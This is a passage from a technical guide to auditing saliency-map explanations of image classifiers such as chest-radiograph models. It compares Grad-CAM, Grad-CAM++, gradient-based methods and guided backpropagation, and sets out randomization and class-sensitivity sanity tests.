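The VOC tests used different parts of the collection and separately trained networks, so they are not exact repetitions, but the two methods did swap ranks on nominally the same task. The advantage in localization is also uncertain. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured how much of each map's total brightness fell within the object's exact outline. On ResNet-50, the share was 51 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 58 per cent for Grad-CAM. A supplier that justifies choosing Grad-CAM++ by citing the original paper should therefore show results for its own network and images, using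 a measure on which an all-bright map cannot score best.

### Lerma and Lucas's critique

Lerma and Lucas argue that the derivation is mathematically unsound. It starts from one equation per class, with an unknown weight for every position in every channel. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions, that is 100,352 unknowns. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy such an equation, and nothing in the derivation justifies picking one of them.

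The derivation also treats the position weights as constants when it differentiates, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$. Even if the weights were constant, the derivation would be wrong because it leaves out terms for how changing one activation affects the gradients at others.

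A formula with a faulty derivation can still work well, so Lerma and Lucas also looked at how it behaves in practice. For one image in VGG-16, most of the position weights lay between 0.48 and 0.53 because the second term in the denominator, $g\sum_j A_j^k$, was usually small compared with 2. The weights also clustered around 1/2 across 10,000 images. If every position weight is about 1/2, Grad-CAM++ adds up the positive gradients and halves the total, and normalization removes the factor of a half. The result is almost the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients dropped before averaging.

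Lerma and Lucas compared the three methods on 4,219 ImageNet-style photographs for which the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. To compare two methods, they masked each photograph separately with each method's map, divided the probability from the first by the probability from the second, and took the geometric mean of these ratios. A mean above 1 favours the first method.

| Comparison | Maps computed from scores | Maps computed from probabilities |
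|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive-gradient Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against positive-gradient Grad-CAM | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the gain over Grad-CAM therefore came from dropping negative gradients. An experiment in the original paper supports this. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept both the negative gradients and the position weights, the average drop on VOC 2007 rose from 19.53 to 32.43 per cent, which was worse than plain Grad-CAM.

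The ratios have the same bias towards large maps as average drop, and two different maps can score alike. The position weights being close to 1/2 is stronger evidence for near-equivalence. Individual images can also differ from the average, especially when the maps are computed from scores, because the ratios varied considerably more with scores than with probabilities.

A few position weights were extreme, reaching −83.78 and 42.94 for the single image and about −1.4 million and 560,000 across the whole dataset. Lerma and Lucas see this as a sign of numerical instability, since the denominator can come close to zero. In most convolutional networks, however, these outliers do not affect the map. Activations cannot be negative after a ReLU, so a positive gradient makes the denominator at least 2 and the position weight at most 1/2. Only a negative gradient can bring the denominator near zero,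 and Grad-CAM++ multiplies the weight by zero wherever the gradient is negative.

This protection is absent in layers that allow negative activations, which many vision transformers have. These networks divide an image into patches and combine information from them through an operation called attention. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much maps changed when they altered the image slightly. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ was a little more stable than Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16, a transformer in which every patch can draw on every other, the median change was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, which reached 523 on one image. On another transformer, MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of 100 images. The researchers attribute these failures to denominators close to zero. Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM on transformers with more local forms of attention, so a supplier that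 uses it on a transformer needs to test that particular design.

### Grad-CAM++ under global average pooling

For a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the formula becomes much simpler. The score gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position in channel $k$, so the second term in the denominator is:

$$g\sum_j A_j^k = w_k^c\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j A_j^k\right) = c_k$$

This is the channel's weight times its mean activation, which is exactly what the channel contributes to the class score. Every position weight in the channel is therefore $1/(2 + c_k)$. Adding up $Z$ identical terms gives the channel weight, apart from a factor of $\exp(S^c)$ that all channels share and normalization removes:

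$$\beta_k^c = Z \cdot \frac{1}{2 + c_k} \cdot \frac{\max(w_k^c, 0)}{Z} = \frac{\max(w_k^c, 0)}{2 + c_k}$$

The numerator removes every channel that lowers the class score, and the denominator reduces the weight of channels that raise it a lot. A channel that contributes 10 to the score adds 10/12 to the map's mean, and one that contributes 0.1 adds 0.1/2.1. The first contributes 100 times as much to the score but only 17.5 times as much to the map's mean. In a network with hundreds of channels, most contributions are probably small, in which case the map is close to the positive-gradient version of Grad-CAM.

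The map also depends on the scale of the scores. Lerma and Lucas point out that $\exp(\lambda S^c)$, with any positive $\lambda$, would be as legitimate as $\exp(S^c)$ but would change the denominator to $2 + \lambda c_k$. Engineers often calibrate a classifier's probabilities by dividing all its scores by the same number. This leaves the predicted class and the normalized Grad-CAM map unchanged but shifts the balance between channels in Grad-CAM++, so the auditor needs to know whether the supplier computed the maps before or after calibration.

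### The loss of negative evidence

In the three-position example, the first channel contributes 5/3 to the score, so its Grad-CAM++ weight is 1/(2 + 5/3), or 3/11. The second channel lowers the class score, so its weight is 0. The map is 3/11 × (3, 2, 0), which normalizes to (1, 2/3, 0).

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, normalized | 1 | 0 | 0 |
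| Grad-CAM++, normalized | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

Grad-CAM++ shows the second position at two thirds of full brightness, yet setting the activations there to zero in both channels would raise the score from 1/3 to 1. A bright region in a Grad-CAM++ map therefore shows that features favouring the class are present, but other features in the same place may outweigh them.

The map also doesn't depend on how strongly the second channel counts against the class. Changing that channel's weight from −1 to −10 would lower the score from 1/3 to about −11.7, but the Grad-CAM++ map would still be (1, 2/3, 0). A retrained model could therefore respond quite differently to a hospital tag and still produce the same maps for pneumonia.

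Grad-CAM removes negative evidence only in its final ReLU, so the map before that step still contains it, but Grad-CAM++ discards it before summing the channels. If the activations are non-negative, the Grad-CAM++ map has no negative values even before the final ReLU, so requesting that earlier map does not recover the negative evidence. A second map with the gradients' signs reversed does not solve the problem, because a position with both positive and negative evidence can be bright in both maps, and neither shows which effect is larger.

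This loss also helps to explain the size of Grad-CAM++ maps, since channels that count against the class can no longer cancel the others. The extra highlighting may cover areas that the network cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested a network that ignored the bottom of every image. Grad-CAM++ scored 28.8 for highlighting in that area and Grad-CAM scored 22.7, where the ideal was 0.

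An auditor who receives Grad-CAM++ maps should also ask for signed Grad-CAM maps of the same images, computed for the same layer and class. The supplier has already computed the gradients these require. If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the auditor should rely on the signed map wherever the two disagree. If the network has several fully connected layers, Grad-CAM++ may highlight a small tag that Grad-CAM barely highlights, and the auditor can then cover the tag to test whether it affects the output.

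## Computing pixel-level gradient maps

Pixel-level gradient maps have a value for every pixel instead of one for each cell of a coarse grid, so they appeal to suppliers who want to show fine detail, such as the border of a lesion. Finer detail does not make a map more faithful, and with some of these methods most of the detail comes from the image rather than the model.

### The plain gradient and its noise

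The simplest map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three gradients, of which Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value:

$$M_i^c = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial x_{i,k}}\right|$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is the value of colour $k$ at pixel $i$. The map shows how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

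Taking the absolute value of a gradient discards its sign, which shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that this gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on the background, since brightening a dark ball on a light background makes it harder to see, while brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it easier to see. The handwritten digits in their data are always white on black, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class. Radiographs are more like the digits, since bone is normally brighter than air, so signed gradients may be useful to an auditor.

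Plain gradient maps usually look like scattered dots that follow the object only roughly. Smilkov and colleagues think this is because the gradient fluctuates sharply when the image changes slightly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps whenever such a change switches a unit on or off. In one test, they altered an image too slightly for a person to notice. The network still classified it correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked changed considerably. Plateaus in the score also degrade the map, because important features there have almost no gradient and normalization then brightens the remaining irrelevant pixels.

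Smilkov and colleagues concede that the scattered pixels in a noisy gradient map might be central to the network's decision. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the noise as a flaw of the method or assume that a smoother map is more faithful.

Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme gradients don't darken the rest of the map. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the top one per cent is about 500 pixels, enough to cover a 20-by-20-pixel tag. If the highest values fell on such a tag, capping would hide how far they exceeded the rest.

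### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise:

$$\hat{M}_i^c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel on average, across images close to the original. If the code takes absolute values before averaging, fluctuations of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling.

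Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, though the ideal level varied between images. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the results by eye on 200 images and found SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain gradients, which is evidence that the maps are plausible. They acknowledge that the smoothing might work for a different reason from the one they propose.

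The method introduces its own error because noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, so part of the average comes from images that could not exist. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the resulting share of added noise at up to 12.6 per cent.

### Gradient times input

Some methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's value:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In a deep network, it is what the pixel would add if the network were replaced by its linear approximation at that image.

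The product of the gradient and the pixel's value is zero wherever the pixel's value is zero. If zero stands for black, the map will show a black ball on a white background as dark, even when the classifier correctly recognizes the ball. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so zero stood for an average colour instead. An auditor needs the preprocessing code to know which pixels the map can't highlight.

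Multiplying the gradient by the image also copies the image's edges into the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the structure of the input dominated the product, especially in images with large areas of zero-valued pixels. A crisp outline of the ribs in such a map may therefore come from the radiograph rather than from the gradient.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

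Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input network to show that the gradient can be zero even when the input matters. The network computes $f(x)=\min(x,1)$, so the output rises with $x$ up to 1 and then stays flat. Reducing $x$ from 2 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, but at $x=2$ the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.2 also gives practically 0, because the noise almost never takes $x$ below 1.

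Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of any signal. It averages the gradients along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the difference:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

$F$ is the model's output for the class. The map shows each pixel's contribution to the difference in output between the baseline and the image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

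Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent. They recommend checking the result against a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The map's values must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. With only five points in the example, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the method returns 0.8 instead of 1, so the program needs more points. An auditor can run this check with the map's raw values and the two outputs. A similar check works on the raw Grad-CAM map if the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer.

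Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input. Shapley-Shubik, a method from game theory that also satisfies completeness, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective, but the difference could be serious in an audit. If the second input were a hospital tag, Integrated Gradients would assign it 0, even though removing the tag would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

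### The choice of baseline

In the example of $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, a baseline of 0 gives the input an importance of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. All three values satisfy completeness, so the sum check cannot reveal an unsuitable baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) links the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing, and an image has no obvious equivalent of a missing pixel.

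Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. With a black baseline, however, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so those pixels get no importance. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that such maps mostly fail to highlight dark objects. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin cancer images because black is strongly associated with melanoma and the lesion itself would get no importance.

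Switching to another colour only changes which pixels are hidden. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant baseline hides pixels of its own colour. A white baseline, for example, would hide a metal token on a radiograph. The paper's alternative, expected gradients, averages over many baselines drawn from a dataset. Others use random noise as the baseline. The choice can also affect the signs of the attributions. In a synthetic test in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), a baseline that resembled the data gave only positive values, while one outside the data gave both positive and negative ones.

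If an auditor suspects that the classifier relies on a particular tag, the most informative baseline is the same radiograph with the tag painted out. Every pixel outside the tag then gets a value of zero, and the values on the tag add up to the change in output when the tag is removed. The auditor can also find that total without a map, by running the classifier on both images and subtracting one output from the other.

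### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass backwards through a ReLU. The ordinary rule blocks the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus instead blocks negative gradients. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combines the two rules in guided backpropagation. If $z$ is the ReLU's input and $R$ is the gradient arriving from the layer above, a unit passes $R$ down only if $z>0$ and $R>0$, and otherwise passes down zero.

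| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU input, $z$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient from above, $R$ | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Passed down, plain gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Passed down, deconvolution | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed down, guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues designed the method to show which parts of an image activate a given unit, and they note that the result is not a true gradient. Its maps have sharp outlines and little noise, which makes them look like the best explanations.

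Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation maps look sharp largely because they reconstruct the image. They start with a small convolutional network with random weights. A filter is active on a patch only if it resembles the patch at least slightly, so the average of many active filters looks like the patch. The plain gradient sums these filters with both positive and negative weights, which produces noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights, so the sum looks like the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that, with enough filters, the map approaches the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

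Small filters are essential to this effect because recovering a patch takes far fewer filters than recovering a whole image. In experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced an image of a cat better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

Training makes the reconstruction partial because the filters learn to respond to edges and other patterns, so plain background drops out and the object's outline remains. Nie and colleagues compared a trained VGG-16's maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The guided maps differed much less between classes than the plain gradients. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. This changed the plain gradient greatly but the guided map hardly at all. A noisy map can change a lot without pointing to a different object, so these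 results are stronger evidence against guided backpropagation than in favour of the plain gradient.

A guided map therefore mainly shows which edges and textures pass through the convolutional layers. The ribs and the lettering on a hospital tag would probably stand out whether or not they affected the score. Guided backpropagation also failed the randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

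### Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM++

Selvaraju and colleagues combine the detail of guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM's ability to distinguish classes. They enlarge the Grad-CAM map $L^c$ to the size of the image and multiply it by the guided map $G^c$, pixel by pixel:

$$\mathrm{Guided}_i^c = \mathrm{up}(L^c)_i \cdot G_i^c$$

The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows which edges and textures lie in the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define Guided Grad-CAM++ in the same way, but replace the Grad-CAM map in the product with the Grad-CAM++ map.

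In one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples, the map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears but leaves out the dog beside it. They may be right that the stripes are important for identifying that kind of cat, but the map is weak evidence for this. Almost all the information about the class comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map, and guided backpropagation would draw sharp stripes in that region whether or not the network used them to identify the cat. On a chest radiograph, the combined map might show fine lines inside a bright cell of the coarse map, and an auditor could not tell whether the network used those lines or something else in the cell.

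The product also has the faults of its first factor, the Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ map. Guided Grad-CAM omits regions that Grad-CAM's ReLU has set to zero, and Guided Grad-CAM++ can show sharp detail in a region that lowers the score on balance.

### Choosing between the methods

Recent reviews do not name a best method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on assumptions, such as the baseline or the path to it. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, because the methods define importance differently. Such conflicts are common. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider formal properties such as completeness desirable but not enough to make an explanation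 useful.

The audit plan should therefore fix the method and its settings in advance, as it should the layer for Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report such assumptions alongside their maps, and a supplier can do the same. Integrated Gradients has an advantage as evidence that a model used a certain region, because its arithmetic can be checked. Guided backpropagation and methods that combine it with others are better left out of that evidence.

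| Method | Resolution | Class specificity | Cost per map | Free settings | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel | Changes with the class, but noisy | One backward pass | Sign or absolute value, cap | A dark pixel has no effect on the score |
| Gradient times input | Pixel | As for the plain gradient, but image edges can mask it | One backward pass | Meaning of zero, sign | Sharp outlines come from the model |
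| SmoothGrad | Pixel, smoothed | Changes with the class | About 50 backward passes | Noise level, number of copies | Less noise means greater faithfulness |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Changes with the class, but image edges can mask it | 20 to 300 backward passes | Baseline, path, number of points | The values hold for any baseline |
| Guided backpropagation | Pixel | Very low | One modified backward pass | Target unit, display | Visible detail drove the prediction |
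| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixel detail within coarse regions | From the Grad-CAM map only | Grad-CAM plus one modified backward pass | As for Grad-CAM | The fine detail is specific to the class |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | Pixel detail within coarse regions | From the Grad-CAM++ map only | Grad-CAM++ plus one modified backward pass | As for Grad-CAM++ | All the detail supports the class |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 | High | One partial backward pass | Layer, score or probability | The smooth outline traces an organ |
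| Grad-CAM++ | Same as Grad-CAM | Lower where classes share positive features | One partial backward pass | Layer, smooth function, scale of scores | A bright region raises the score on balance |

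## Testing whether the map responds to the model, the class and the image

A saliency map that explains a prediction has to depend on the network, the class and the image that produced it. If the map stays the same when one of these is changed, it contains no information about that one. Checking for this takes little extra work because the tests mostly reuse the code that drew the maps, and an auditor can run them before considering what the maps highlight.

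### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues compare a trained network's maps with those of a network that has the same design but random weights. The random network knows nothing about pneumonia, so a method that draws the same map for both cannot show what the trained network learned. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the method, layer and settings, and choose images at random from those the classifier will meet in service.
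2. Draw the maps from the trained network and save their signed values.
3. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and redraw the maps for the same images and classes.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
5. At each stage, measure how similar each map is to the original.

Spearman's rank correlation is a common measure of how similar two maps are. It ranks the positions in each map by value and compares the rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if the maps are unrelated. As a reference for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared pixel-level maps with random noise and got averages very close to zero. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and have few cells, so they can resemble each other by chance. For these, the similarity between maps of different images is a better reference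 than random noise.

Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and to small networks that recognized handwritten digits or clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, no matter how many layers were randomized. The researchers also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a completely randomized one.

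Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible after several rounds of randomization. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the values, but when they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An auditor who compares such maps by eye could therefore mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

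Grad-CAM++ needs its own test because Grad-CAM's result does not apply to it. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) compared maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after randomizing VGG-16. The earlier the layer they used for Grad-CAM++, the less its maps changed. They attribute this to keeping only positive gradients, which lets the map highlight whatever stands out in the image.

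### Retraining on shuffled labels

In the other version of the test, the developer randomizes the training data by shuffling the labels among the images, trains a network of the same design on it, and compares its maps with the original network's. Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on shuffled labels until they were more than 95 per cent accurate on the training data. The networks could only have memorized the labels, and on new images they did no better than guessing.

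When the network was trained on shuffled labels, plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so they would have looked plausible to anyone who did not know the labels had been shuffled. If a supplier's maps highlight the lungs just as clearly after training on shuffled diagnoses, they do not show that the network learned any connection between lungs and disease.

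This version requires a full training run and access to the training data. An auditor might reasonably ask for it only when the result of randomizing the weights is unclear.

### The dispute over randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task as well as the method. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. A correct map of the trained network should also highlight the digit. The two maps could then look alike even if the method were sound.

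To avoid this, they designed tasks in which a correct map had to differ from a random network's. For one task, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. For another, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on these tasks.

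Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye on a few simple tasks, so their results are not enough to justify using guided backpropagation on radiographs. They do show that a method that passes or fails a published test may not do the same with another classifier. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), for instance, Grad-CAM maps degraded strongly under randomization but plain gradient maps did not. The test therefore has to use the supplier's network and images.

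The objection matters less if the supplier's maps fail the test. Lungs fill much of every chest radiograph, so a trained network and one with random weights might both produce maps that highlight them. The method could be insensitive to the weights, or the lungs could be the right answer for both networks. In either case, the highlighted lungs are not evidence of what the trained network learned, because the random network's map highlights them too.

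Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize the way researchers score the comparison. Many use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 m_1 m_2 + a}{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + a}\cdot\frac{2q + b}{v_1 + v_2 + b}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means of the two patches, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their variances, $q$ is their covariance, and $a$ and $b$ are small constants. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole product. A useless method therefore gets the best possible score, because its maps seem to change completely when the weights do. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their good performance.

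SSIM can also make a method look worse than it is. In the Inception v3 test, Grad-CAM had one of the highest similarity scores, along with the two guided methods, but Adebayo and colleagues counted only the guided methods as failures.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map may change only partly when the upper layers are randomized. The feature maps below those layers stay the same, so positions where those maps are inactive remain unimportant whatever the upper layers' weights are. In the three-position example, changing the class weights from +1 and −1 to −0.2 and 0.5 changes the raw Grad-CAM map from (1, −2/3, 0) to (−0.2, 0.53, 0). The third position stays at zero because neither channel is active there.

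Strongly active places also tend to remain important when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues consider a single unit that receives two equal-sized groups of activations through random weights. They prove that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other, the smaller ones outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones at most about 3 per cent of the time.

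In ResNets, shortcut connections carry activations past some layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the maps barely changed. A faithful map should behave this way, because the network had hardly changed. The test report should therefore include the class scores at each stage, so an auditor can see whether the map had a change to reflect.

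Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but conclude that the test can only show whether a method passes, not rank the methods that pass. They point out that guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the network's output. This result offers limited reassurance for an audit, because in photographs with one prominent object, a method that outlined the object without depending on the model at all would probably do well too.

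### Randomization tests on object detectors

Object detectors draw boxes around objects and classify them, so each detection has a class score and four box coordinates to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized three detectors and explained their outputs with guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They scored the changes in the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector.

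| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. Part of the reason is that guided backpropagation works differently on different detectors. It differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on EfficientDet-D0, which has none.

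Faster R-CNN's maps developed a checkerboard pattern that persisted as the weights became random. The pattern kept SSIM high even when the bright area moved, which is another reason to inspect the maps as well as the SSIM scores. The scores come from only 15 images and do not cover Grad-CAM, so a detector's supplier cannot use them in place of its own test.

### Changing the target class

In the class test, the auditor keeps the network and image fixed and computes a second map for another class. If the supplier says a map shows why the classifier chose "pneumonia", the map for a finding with different visual signs should look different. The auditor can compare the two maps by their rank correlation or by the share of their brightest pixels that overlap. Each extra map takes only one backward pass.

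Khakzar and colleagues used a rank correlation based on the edges in the maps to compare VGG-16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on photographs from VOC 2007. For photographs with several kinds of object, they also checked whether the brightest point of each class's map fell on an object of that class. They then repeated this check using the top class's map for every class in the photograph. Accuracy should fall sharply in the repeated check if a method produces different maps for different classes.

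| Method | Correlation between classes | Accuracy with each class's own map | Accuracy with the top class's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2% | 54.1% |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |

Using the wrong class's map lowered the score by about 25 percentage points for Grad-CAM, 12 for Grad-CAM++ and about 1 for guided backpropagation. When the researchers changed Grad-CAM to take absolute values before summing the channels, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, since negative evidence often separates one class from another.

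A saliency method can easily pass a test that compares its maps for the most and least likely classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the maps for the two most likely classes instead. They started with 1,000 ImageNet photographs per network and kept those that the network classified correctly. They took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each map and measured how many the two maps shared. For each method and network, they tested whether the median overlap was below 50 per cent. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a pass.

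| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed on only one of the four networks, while CASE, the researchers' own variant of Grad-CAM, passed on all four. CASE finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as their average gradient. Its success on this test is unsurprising because it was built to reduce overlap between classes.

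Grad-CAM++ was more sensitive to the class than Grad-CAM on VGG-19, but Khakzar and colleagues found the opposite on the closely related VGG-16. The two studies used different pairs of classes and different measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but neither study settles which method is more sensitive.

The result for DenseNet-201 depended on the layer. Every method passed when Williamson and colleagues used the last convolution, but Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both failed, with p-values of 1, when they switched to the normalization layer just before the pooling. They attribute the earlier success to sparse activation, since fewer than 20 of the convolution's channels were active for a typical class. The network's design suggests another reason. The last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that the classifier uses, so a map from that layer omits most of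 the evidence. A supplier could pass the class test by choosing such a layer.

The 50 per cent threshold is lenient, because two randomly chosen sets of pixels of this size would share only about 5 per cent of their pixels. The measure is also crude for coarse maps. On a 7 by 7 grid, the brightest 5 per cent of the image covers about two and a half cells, so a slight shift in the peak can change the overlap a lot.

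High overlap between the maps for two classes isn't always a fault. The two most likely classes for a photograph of a dog are often similar breeds, and the network may use the same part of the dog as evidence for both. An auditor should therefore choose pairs of classes whose evidence should appear in different places, such as an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, and include images that show both.

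When two maps overlap, subtracting one raw map from the other can show what separates the classes. Suppose the raw maps are (5, 1, 0) for pneumonia and (5, 0, 0.5) for an enlarged heart. After normalization, both are brightest at the first position and look almost the same. Subtracting the second raw map from the first gives (0, 1, −0.5), so the first position favours neither class. If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, these differences add up to the gap between the two class scores, excluding the biases.

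### Changing the image

A method can pass both of the previous tests and still draw much the same map for every image. To check, the auditor draws maps for many images using the same class and correlates each map with the average of the others. If nearly all the correlations are close to 1, the maps depend little on the individual image. The auditor should also compare the maps with one for a blank image, which shows what the method highlights when the image has no content.

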